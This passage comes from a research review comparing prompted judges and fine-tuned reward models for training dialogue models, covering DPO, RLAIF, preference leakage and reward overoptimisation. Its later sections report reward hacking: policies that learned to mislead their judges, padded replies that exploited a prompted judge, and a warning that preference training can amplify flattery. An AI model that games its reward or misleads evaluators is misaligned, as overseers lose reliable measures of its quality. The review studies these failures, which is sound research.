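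It is unclear why the two models differ. The reward model gives some credit for naturalness, as its designers acknowledge, and the calm-based dialogue model seems to have gained reward by becoming more natural. Youri's reward rose without its replies becoming more natural, so the increase must have come from something else. DPO can only compare replies that the dialogue model already writes, so if most of youri's replies were awkward, many of its pairs would have contained two awkward replies.

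### Nobody trained on the prompted judge

Yoshida and colleagues tested four scorers but trained dialogue models with only the best one. They never trained calm or youri on scores from GPT-3.5. The study therefore compares how well the scorers agree with people, but not how well each works for training a dialogue model. Even if its training results are all correct, a prompted judge might have produced equally good models for less money.

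The later work doesn't appear to fill the gap. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Yoshida and colleagues again describe comparing prompted and fine-tuned reward models and then training with "the most effective" one. The missing comparison might instead be in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Modeling LLM-based Dialogue Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Response Generation* (吉田, 2026), but its library record lists preference optimisation as a subject without mentioning such an experiment.

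It is tempting to assume the answer, since a scorer with a correlation of 0.81 must surely train a better model than one with 0.29. The correlations can be turned into a rough error rate for DPO labels. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that a scorer puts two random conversations in the same order as people do is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

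where *ρ* is the Spearman correlation. This gives 81 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 60 per cent for GPT-3.5. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time still points the right way on balance. If its mistakes were random, about ten times as many pairs would make up for them, and extra pairs from a prompted judge cost very little.

However, the mistakes are unlikely to be random, and both percentages are for pairs of different conversations. The gap between the scorers could be wider or narrower for two replies to the same context. Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy it trains, so a scorer's effect on training has to be measured.

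### A scorer before and after fine-tuning

The nearest direct comparison comes from work on helpful assistants. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy on scores from a language model and, separately, on scores from a fine-tuned version of that model.

Their scorer doesn't write a number. It takes the place of the user and calculates how likely she would be to react well or badly. The researchers wrote lists of positive follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!". The reward for reply *y* in context *x* is

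$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x, y) - \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x, y)$$

where *F⁺* and *F⁻* are the two lists. The team used ten phrases of each kind for understanding, ten for engagement and ten for following instructions, and averaged the three results.

Suppose that after one reply to the user who failed her driving test, the positive phrases have an average log probability of -12 and the negative ones -15. The reward is the difference, 3. If another reply gives -14 and -13, its reward is -1. The subtraction is necessary because a short or common phrase is likely after almost anything. With both lists, the scores from Llama-3-8B had an average correlation of 0.43 with reference ratings on four test sets. The average correlation was 0.17 with the positive phrases alone and -0.12 with the negative ones alone.

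The team fine-tuned the scorer on 100,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's comments on other models' answers. GPT-3.5 first rewrote each comment as something a user might say, and the scorer learned to produce the rewritten comment in the user's place. Fine-tuning raised the scorer's average correlation from 0.43 to 0.58, and its accuracy on pairs of replies from 66.4 to 71.0 per cent.

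The policy, also Llama-3-8B, then generated several replies to each prompt. The researchers used the reply with the highest reward as the accepted one for DPO and the reply with the lowest as the rejected one. They repeated the procedure with two conventional reward models, PairRM, trained on about 490,000 annotations by people or GPT-4, and ArmoRM, trained on about a million. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of answers that beat a reference model's, and FLASK scores are average ratings out of 5.

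| Scorer used to label the pairs | Scorer's accuracy on pairs (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | | 28.7 | 20.6 | 3.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 66.4 | 32.6 | 22.2 | 3.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on comments | 71.0 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 3.83 |
| PairRM | 65.5 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 3.81 |
| ArmoRM | 76.3 | 41.4 | 28.4 | 3.81 |

Fine-tuning the scorer helped the policy a little. The gain of 2.6 points on AlpacaEval could be due to chance on a test with 805 prompts, and so could the gain on Arena-Hard. But the team also used a different set of prompts, a second policy (Qwen2-7B), a second training method and two more benchmarks, and the policy did better with the fine-tuned scorer in all 16 comparisons. The largest difference for the Llama policy was on WildBench, where it beat its starting version 63.6 per cent of the time when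 trained with the fine-tuned scorer and 57.6 per cent when trained with the original.

The results for Qwen are harder to interpret because the fine-tuned scorer was always Llama, while the untuned scorer for the Qwen policy seems to have been Qwen itself. Training with the untuned scorer lowered the Qwen policy's AlpacaEval score slightly, from 29.7 to 28.8, while training with the fine-tuned one raised it to 34.3. Some of that difference may come from Llama being the better scorer for this purpose rather than from fine-tuning.

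PairRM, the odd case in the table, was slightly less accurate on pairs than the untuned Llama scorer, but the policy trained with it did better on all three benchmarks than the one trained with the Llama scorer. Ranking the two scorers by their agreement with reference judgements would have put them in the wrong order.

This evidence is only suggestive for dialogue impressions. The untuned scorer is not quite a prompted judge, because it was not prompted for a rating. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a prompted judge, with an accuracy of 65.7 per cent, but did not train a policy on its scores. The tasks were mostly single requests for help, and the graders were language models. GPT-4 wrote the comments behind the fine-tuned scorer and also graded AlpacaEval and FLASK, so fine-tuning may have taught the scorer, and through it the policy, to favour responses that GPT-4 rates highly. There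 were no human raters, who could have ruled this out.

### When people judge the trained model

Other researchers have asked people to judge dialogue models trained with either a fine-tuned reward model or a prompted judge. For prompted judges, the strongest result is still Wu and colleagues' document-writing study, in which 201 people were more satisfied with an assistant whose reward came partly from a language model's ratings. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds a smaller blind comparison. Its reward also comes from a pipeline of prompts, but it covers open-ended requests in general, not just conversation. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7 per cent of cases and the original in 8.7 per cent.

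The remaining 40.6 per cent were ties. The majority vote of four language models went to the trained model in 63.3 per cent of cases and to the original in 13.3 per cent. Excluding ties, people chose the trained model 85 per cent of the time and the language models 83 per cent, so the main difference was that people declared more ties. By Yoshida and colleagues' definition, the human result would be a Win of 0.91. The annotators were not experts, and the researchers call the test a diagnostic check.

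Human results are more mixed for fine-tuned reward models. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, people found both a gain and a loss for the text-only model, but they judged only 150 samples from the video conversations and 100 from the synthetic dialogues. In Sotopia-RL, human ratings showed less improvement than GPT-4o's ratings.

A dialogue model can earn higher rewards in training and still get low ratings from people. In *Improvement of an Active Listening Dialogue Model with Reinforcement Learning*, a Japanese project, Matsumoto and Ando want a system that can listen to elderly people in care, where staff have little time to do so. Better templates for building the reward model led their earlier model to earn higher rewards during training and use a larger share of listening phrases, but several of the human ratings stayed low. In response, they changed which expressions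 earn a reward and chose respect and empathy as the qualities to test.

Comparing these studies can't show which scorer trains better dialogue models, because they differ in the starting model, the task, the algorithm and the questions people were asked. Answering that requires training the same dialogue model with each type of scorer, and several projects have come close to doing this. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for emotional conversation, first prompted leading language models to judge how human a reply sounds. These judges could not reliably tell better replies from worse ones, so the team trained its own reward models and used those for reinforcement learning.

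That decision was sensible on the evidence, but it was made at the same point as Yoshida and colleagues' and for the same reason: the prompted judges had failed a scoring test. *Echo-N1* also shows why such a test can't settle the question. One of its two trained reward models judged replies without their context. It performed reasonably well by itself, but the dialogue model trained on it learned to write replies that sounded natural and made less sense. Only the version of the reward model that read the context was usable.

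*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) has the opposite gap, because it doesn't test a fine-tuned reward model. It trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a prompted copy of the same small model, and compares the result with SFT and with the untrained model. Two blind annotators judged 100 replies from each version against what a real person had said next. Adding a version trained on a fine-tuned reward model would have provided the missing experiment, at least for everyday conversation.

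Some recent work in counselling uses neither a fine-tuned reward model nor a prompted judge. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher reward when the model's sequence of strategies, such as reassurance followed by a question, is closer to the sequence a human supporter used. The paper calculates the reward by dividing the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracting the result from one. In the best-performing set-up, training with GRPO raised this match from 34.3 to 38.0 per cent, but BLEU-4, one measure of overlap with the supporter's actual wording, fell slightly from 3.88 to 3.71.

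Most of the gains in this field are still measured by automatic graders, and there is reason to distrust these graders on trained dialogue models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality with people's. The correlation was 0.63 for replies written by humans and almost exactly zero for replies written by a language model, partly because both the judge and the people gave nearly all of the model's replies high marks. Adding more randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised the correlation for the model's replies to 0.66. A grader validated only on human conversation may therefore be unable to tell a trained dialogue model from an untrained one.

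## Can a trained reward model surpass the judge it learned from?

A reward model can be more accurate than any single judgement it learned from, because training averages out the judge's random errors, though not its consistent ones. The evidence is more mixed on whether a dialogue model trained with the reward model ends up better than if the judge had trained it directly, either by scoring its replies during training or by writing replies for it to imitate. Below, "labeller" means whoever or whatever supplies the judgements, and "student" means the reward model trained on them.

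### Noise averages out, but bias doesn't

Suppose a labeller's score for a reply is

$$\ell = q + b + e$$

Here *q* is the reply's true quality. The bias *b* is an error that depends on something in the reply, such as extra points for length. The noise *e* is an error that nothing in the reply predicts. If the three are independent and *q* has a variance of 1, the correlation between a label and true quality is

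$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}}$$

If the bias has a variance of 0.5 and the noise a variance of 1, one judgement has a correlation of 1/√2.5, or 0.63, with true quality. A perfect student with unlimited labels learns the average label for each kind of reply, which is *q* + *b*, so its correlation is 1/√1.5, or 0.82. This correlation will never reach 1, because every new batch of labels gives long replies the same extra points.

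A real student adds errors of its own, so it outperforms a single judgement only when those errors are smaller than the noise it removes. If its errors are independent of everything else and have a variance of 0.5, its correlation is 0.71. With a variance of 1.5, the correlation drops to 0.58, which is worse than that of a single judgement.

Developers could also ask the judge the same question ten times and average the answers, which would give 0.79 if the noise were independent each time. But a judge may make the same mistake about a given reply every time. Averaging can't remove that mistake, but a reward model can partly smooth it out by learning from many different replies. When Lee and colleagues sampled several explanations for each comparison and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement with people fell.

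Their experiments also allow a rough comparison of students with their labellers. The figures are percentages of agreement with human choices between two summaries:

| Labeller | Labeller's agreement | Student's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest PaLM 2, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7 | 66.4 |
| Largest PaLM 2, basic prompt | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Largest PaLM 2, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0 | 74.2 |

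Two of the three students did better than their labeller, although all three were built on the smallest PaLM 2. However, Lee and colleagues tested the labellers only on comparisons where the human raters felt confident, and tested the students on a different set that apparently had no such filter. If the second set was harder, these figures understate how well the students did.

A student need not inherit its labeller's preference for one position. When the smallest labeller picked the same position in both orders, it picked the second one 99 per cent of the time. A reward model that scores one reply at a time receives no information about order, so if developers shuffle the replies, this preference only adds noise to the student's training labels.

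### What human labels add

Lee and colleagues also trained reward models on human choices. These agreed with new human choices more often than the models trained on AI labels did, at 79.3 versus 74.2 per cent for summaries, 76.0 versus 67.8 for helpfulness and 72.1 versus 69.7 for harmlessness. Part of this advantage may come from biases that people share. If raters prefer long answers, a model that has learned to score long answers higher will look more accurate when tested against those raters.

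Human labels can train a better student even when each one is less reliable than an AI label. Suppose people's ratings have a bias variance of only 0.2 but a noise variance of 2. The table gives the correlation with true quality when several labels for each reply are averaged:

| Labels per reply | AI judge (bias 0.5, noise 1) | People (bias 0.2, noise 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
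| 10 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.91 |

These variances are invented, and if people were more biased than the judge, the judge would do better in every row. The number of raters also matters. One rater's generosity is a bias if that person rates everything, but it is closer to noise when 32 people share the work, as in JTransformer-Eval. Any habits that all 32 share are still a bias.

A developer could also use a small set of human ratings to correct a judge. If a few hundred ratings showed that the judge gives extra points for length, the developer could subtract those points. Removing four fifths of the bias variance in the first example would raise the perfect student's correlation from 0.82 to 0.95. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including proofs that such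 methods can recover human preferences.

Pooling the two kinds of label may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the SFT model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent with human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance.

### Learning from several judges

Judges may have different biases, which partly cancel when their scores are averaged. If three judges have unrelated biases, each with a variance of 0.5, their average has a bias variance of 0.17, and a perfect student reaches 0.93. If half of each judge's bias variance is shared, a perfect student of three judges reaches 0.87, and adding more judges can't raise that above 0.89. Some shared bias seems likely, since language models learn from much of the same text.

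Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained one small judge on discussions among several larger ones. Each member of the panel first gives a verdict and a confidence rating independently. If they disagree, they read one another's reasons and may change their verdicts, and a final judge decides if they still can't agree. The team started with 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label. They trained Qwen3-14B to write out a whole discussion by itself, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

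The table shows accuracy on two tests of judging. PPE contains pairs of answers in several languages. Its scores are low, possibly because ties count as a third verdict.

| | RewardBench (%) | PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 86.2 | |
| Trained student | 91.3 | 45.6 |
| Trained student, adapted to the type of test | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| Panel | 94.5 | 46.3 |

The student performed nearly as well as a panel with 260 billion parameters in total and took about half as long (1.5 minutes per 100 cases, compared with 2.9). It scored below the panel except on PPE, where it led by 0.4 points after extra training on a few hundred labelled examples. Even with about 16,000 cases, a lead that small could be due to chance.

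The student also benefited from human labels. The team threw away the discussions whose verdicts disagreed with those labels, which was more than half of them if all 20,000 pairs went through the panel. This filter removes many cases in which the panel's bias led it to the wrong answer. So even if the student had clearly beaten the panel, that would not have shown that averaging out noise was enough.

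The discussions themselves seem to have helped. After the first stage of training, a student that learned only from labels scored 76.3 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 78.6 for one that learned from majority votes without discussion and 83.8 for one that learned from discussions. The gaps on RewardBench were much smaller (87.8, 88.5 and 89.5). None of these tests requires an impression of a whole conversation, where the judges' biases could be quite different.

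### Using the judge's scores directly

The best-known test of whether a reward model or its labeller trains the better policy dates from 2023, when Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 to train a policy of the same size to write summaries. In one version, a reward model learned from the labeller's choices. In the other, the labeller itself scored each new summary during training. Human evaluators compared the results, and the last column estimates what they would have chosen if the summaries had been equally long:

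| Comparison | First policy wins (%) | At equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small labeller, against SFT | 68 | 59 |
| Reward model, large labeller, against SFT | 71 | 59 |
| Small labeller's direct scores, against SFT | 74 | 65 |
| Direct scores against reward model, both with the small labeller | 60 | 56 |

Direct scoring produced the better policy, even though the reward model seemed more accurate than the labeller in the earlier comparison. Those accuracy figures may not apply here, because they measure how well the labeller chose between two summaries, whereas direct scoring used ratings from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost some information when it learned from the labels, and that it became less reliable as the policy's writing moved away from its training text, which is less of a problem for a prompted judge.

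The same experiments show that a labeller need not be larger than the model it helps to train. The policy trained with the small labeller beat SFT nearly as often as the one trained with the large labeller, and equally often after correcting for length.

For helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model. People preferred the trained version to the original 66 per cent of the time. The model could therefore improve on its starting level by learning from its own judgements, which is possible if it recognises good replies more reliably than it writes them. Longer replies may explain part of the gain, and the published length corrections don't cover this comparison.

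### Copying the judge's replies

A developer with a strong judge could also skip the scores and have the judge write replies for the dialogue model to copy. In 2024 experiments by Sharma and colleagues, plain SFT on such replies matched or beat RLAIF. The researchers used single questions from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. For RLAIF, they trained on written answers to 10 per cent of the questions and used DPO with AI feedback on the other 90 per cent. For plain SFT, they trained on written answers to all the questions.

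GPT-4's feedback usually raised the win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than ten points when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, but by little or nothing when GPT-4 wrote them. Claude gave similar results when it replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible replies, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's replies usually fall around the 80th percentile, and a weak student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher worked better than learning from comparisons between the student's replies, because those comparisons included almost no very good replies to reinforce. This can't fully explain the main experiments, because one reply in each pair there came from the teacher. They also found that the base model mattered more than whose replies were compared. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1 per cent after training on comparisons that included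 its own replies and 68.5 per cent after training on comparisons that included Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B stayed below 48 per cent with either.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide the clearest challenge to the idea that preference training needs a stronger model. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Two smaller Qwen models, with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, answered the same prompts, and the researchers always treated the larger one's answer as the better. No judge read the answers. The results are averages over eleven benchmarks:

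| Training after SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| DPO, small models' answers, larger model always preferred | 63.4 |
| DPO, small models' answers, GPT-4o as judge | 62.9 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 data, with strong models' answers and GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

DPO on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers even beat SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but Tülu had already had SFT on answers from people and strong models, so more SFT may have helped little.

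DPO can work with weak answers because it learns from the difference between them, so faults that both answers share largely cancel out. In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. A dialogue model can therefore go far beyond its training examples in whichever direction the labels favour. If a judge slightly prefers flattery, the trained model may become much more flattering than either reply in any pair.

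Most of the eleven benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, knowledge and code. Model size is a reasonable guide to quality in these areas, and it matched GPT-4o's choices 80.5 per cent of the time. There is less reason to expect a larger model to give a better impression of trust or empathy, so those qualities probably still need a judge.

### When the evaluator is related to the labeller

If the labeller also evaluates the finished dialogue model, it will count its own bias as improvement. In the first example, a perfect student's score was *q* + *b*, where quality *q* had a variance of 1 and bias *b* had a variance of 0.5. If training raises that score by 0.9, and quality and bias rise in proportion to their variances, 0.6 of the gain is real and 0.3 is bias. The labeller would measure the full 0.9. An evaluator whose bias is equally large and has a correlation of 0.5 with the labeller's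 would measure 0.75, and one whose bias is unrelated would measure the true 0.6. Using more test conversations would reduce the random error in each estimate but not the error caused by bias.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a model too highly because the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. The judge and the supplier may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. All three original models judged the results.

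Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate of the copy trained on model *i*'s answers when model *j* is the judge. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

where AVG(*i*, *j*) is the mean of WR(*i*, *i*) and WR(*i*, *j*). If each copy wins 62 per cent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38 per cent with the other's, the score is 24 per cent. These are the averages for Mistral-7B copies, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the sources of the training data:

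| Relation between data source and judge, or training method | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model, SFT | 23.6 |
| Judge's preferences inherited through another model, SFT | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, similar version, SFT | 8.9 |
| Same family, older version, SFT | 2.8 |
| Same model, DPO on its choices between replies | 5.2 |

The DPO row is the closest to RLAIF. A score of 5.2 would correspond to win rates of about 53 and 47 per cent, so the effect is modest but could account for a small reported gain. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed little or no leakage, as its score was close to zero even with SFT.

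The judges couldn't reliably recognise answers from their own students, although a small classifier could tell the three copies apart 82 per cent of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Li and colleagues found less leakage on mathematics than on subjective tasks such as writing, which suggests that leakage may be a problem when judging impressions of dialogue.

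These results also weaken the case for SFT made by Sharma and colleagues, who used the same model as critic and evaluator, partly to give AI feedback a fair chance. The SFT model had been trained to imitate that evaluator's answers, and in Li and colleagues' tests this kind of training caused more than four times as much leakage as DPO. Some of SFT's apparent strength may therefore have come from GPT-4 and Claude favoring their own style. The study had no human raters, who could have settled this.

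An independent evaluator should at least come from a different model family and have had no part in producing the labels or training replies, but even that may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label data for fine-tuning smaller judges, which then agreed closely with it. Some policies trained with these judges got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and one also did very well with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the labelling. When the researchers read the policies' answers, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges.

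Human ratings can reveal an inflated gain, as in Sotopia-RL, and can also help correct an automatic evaluator. Li and colleagues tested judges on pairs that people had already compared, and measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured its own student than the other model. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help.

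For a dialogue model, the raters should hold full conversations without knowing which version they are talking to, and the analysis should account for reply length. To test whether the reward model adds anything, the raters should also talk to one version trained on the judge's direct scores and another trained to copy the judge's replies. If the reward model learned from human ratings, the evaluation needs new raters, because the original ones would have the same biases.

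## What goes wrong when a dialogue model is optimised hard against either signal?

The policies that misled the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments are a clear case of reward hacking, because their reward rose while the quality it stood for did not. The same experiments also showed a more ordinary pattern, in which policies trained with judges that don't reason first kept getting higher rewards from the training judge, but after a while began to get lower rewards from a stronger judge that served as the standard.

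A scorer can do well on a test set and still cause this problem. The test set contains replies collected before training, whereas training reinforces whatever scores highest, including replies that the scorer overrates. Suppose the scorer badly overrates a kind of reply that the starting model produces one time in a thousand. A test set of 160 replies would have an 85 per cent chance of containing none of these, and one or two would hardly change a correlation.

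Training can make these rare replies common, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under the objective that Lee and colleagues used, the policy with the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, r(y \mid x)\right)$$

With their β of 0.05, the fraction is 19. If the overrated replies score 0.5 higher than the rest on a scale from -1 to 1, their odds grow by a factor of exp(9.5), or about 13,000. Their share of all replies rises from 0.1 to 93 per cent. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

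### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained GPT-3 policies on the smaller models' scores.

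The gold score rose at first and then fell. With PPO it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the curve runs as follows:

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Gold score (start = 0) |
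|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 225 | -1.25 |

The policy performs best at a distance *d* of about 4.5, and by 12.2 it is no better than when it started. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watches only that score sees what looks like steady progress.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random, normally distributed scoring errors wouldn't explain the fall, because they shrink the gain in quality without reversing it.

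More training data and larger reward models both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score over one pass, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Yoshida and colleagues made ten passes over only 1,280 conversations, but each conversation had twelve numerical ratings and their base model was newer, so the 2,000-comparison threshold may not apply to their work.

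DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimisation, even though it normally has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure the quality of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. The formula for PPO also fitted those results well.

Later work has linked the safe amount of drift to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

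$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of quality among replies, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and a *p* of 0.1, the logarithm is 7.6, so allowing a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm only to 9.9 and the limit by only 14 per cent.

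Aouad and colleagues tested the relation using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1 per cent. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The team selected or reweighted replies sampled from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

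### Dull replies from a fine-tuned reward model

Yoshida and colleagues found that their reward model gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", which they suggest is why PPO led to dull replies. 吉田 and colleagues add that the output shifted further towards such replies as training went on. Both papers attribute the problem to the ratings, which implicitly include naturalness. A user who has just failed her driving test might find "Yes, I see" natural, but it offers her no sympathy and gives her nothing to respond to.

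PPO hardly changed the average reward, so this isn't a standard case of reward hacking. If dull replies had scored much higher than the others, the average should have risen as they spread. Perhaps they scored about as well as the replies they replaced and rarely scored very badly, so the reward did not discourage them.

Neither paper reports how many replies were dull, so it is also unclear how far the drift went. The human rater tended to prefer calm's PPO replies to those from before training, which would be surprising if most of the PPO replies were as empty as "Yes".

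PPO also raised average perplexity, although "Yes" should be easy to predict. This may be because perplexity is averaged per token. If the starting model gives a two-token reply a total probability of 1 in 1,600, the reply's perplexity is the square root of 1,600, or 40. A chat model that usually writes full sentences could easily give a bare "Yes" a probability that low.

Short replies probably can't explain the worst run, PPO on youri with the Ease reward, where perplexity rose from 22.28 to 913.52. Naturalness fell from 1.97 to 1.77 out of 5. The reward also fell, which suggests unstable training rather than successful hacking. But it fell by only 0.38 points, a small drop for replies to which the starting model assigned such low probability. This suggests that the reward model gave little protection against such a breakdown.

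### Padded replies from a prompted judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a Stanford team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a prompted copy of itself. The model predicted what a person would say next, using 76,052 training examples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues written by people. It wrote 16 replies for each context. The judge gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning to the real reply and one for including all of the real reply's information. The reward was the sum of the two scores.

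The reward rose steadily, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 when the dialogue model answered directly and about 1.8 when it reasoned first. The team also measured the log-probability each trained model assigned to real human replies, where values closer to zero mean better predictions. The last column of the table gives the results of two annotators' blind comparisons with the real replies.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against the real reply (%) |
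|---|---|---|
| None | -3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge's scores | -4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | -10.2 | 0 |
| SFT on real replies | -1.72 | 47.25 |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real reply more likely | -1.24 | 49.75 |

If these log-probabilities are averages per token, the typical probability of a token in a real reply fell from 1 in 35 to 1 in 81 without reasoning, and to 1 in 27,000 with it. The human comparisons are stronger evidence that the replies got worse, because a model can give real replies a low probability and still write good ones in a different style. The raters never chose a reply from either judge-trained model over the real one, although they chose the untrained model's reply more than a third of the time.

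The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated details from the conversation and asked needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, or copied recent turns word for word. Listing alternatives could raise the completeness score, because a reply that covers five possibilities is more likely to include the information in the real reply, and the score has no obvious penalty for the other four. The team blocked some of these behaviours with filters and a reward based on length, but others appeared.

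Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit, but its cost and rate limits ruled it out for training. The small judge had passed a check beforehand, in which its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both measures. Claude's scores had correlations above 0.5 with people's on 50 examples. These checks used replies from before training, so they couldn't show how the small judge would score the padded replies that training produced.

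This failure is striking, but it comes from a weak judge and a narrow task. The judge rewarded similarity to a reference reply, which is very different from rating trust or empathy. Only two people compared the replies. The penalty for drift was also small, with its weight reported as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. A stronger judge asked a better question might have done much better.

### How the two failures differ

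The fine-tuned reward model led to replies that were too short and bland, while the prompted judge led to replies that were too long and eager. Neither scorer penalised the obvious fault. Training on human ratings led the fine-tuned model to score natural replies highly, but nothing in that training singled out dullness as a fault. The Stanford judge scored replies using questions about meaning and information, but none of them covered whether a person would talk that way.

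The two failures also look different in the training figures. In the Stanford experiment the reward rose sharply, so the developers needed human comparisons or the probability of real replies to see the damage. In Yoshida and colleagues' PPO runs the reward stayed flat, which was a warning. Their perplexity figure, calculated by running the trained model's replies through the starting model, can reveal strange new replies. A developer could use it alongside the Stanford log-probabilities, which can show whether the trained model has become worse at predicting human replies.

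A prompted judge is easier to correct than a fine-tuned reward model, at least at first. The developer can add an instruction to mark down padding, whereas a fine-tuned model may need new ratings of dull replies. But the two studies don't show that prompted judges are safer, because they differ in language, algorithm, task and reward.

Other studies have also found that prompted judges can be exploited. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that zero-shot judges of mathematics are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning, and that the replies that fool them are ordinary wrong solutions with no special trick. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges without a reference answer rewarded plausible answers over correct ones. When the judge had to work out its own answer before grading, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent, but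 this remedy has no clear equivalent for judging empathy.

### Penalties for drift, length and sameness

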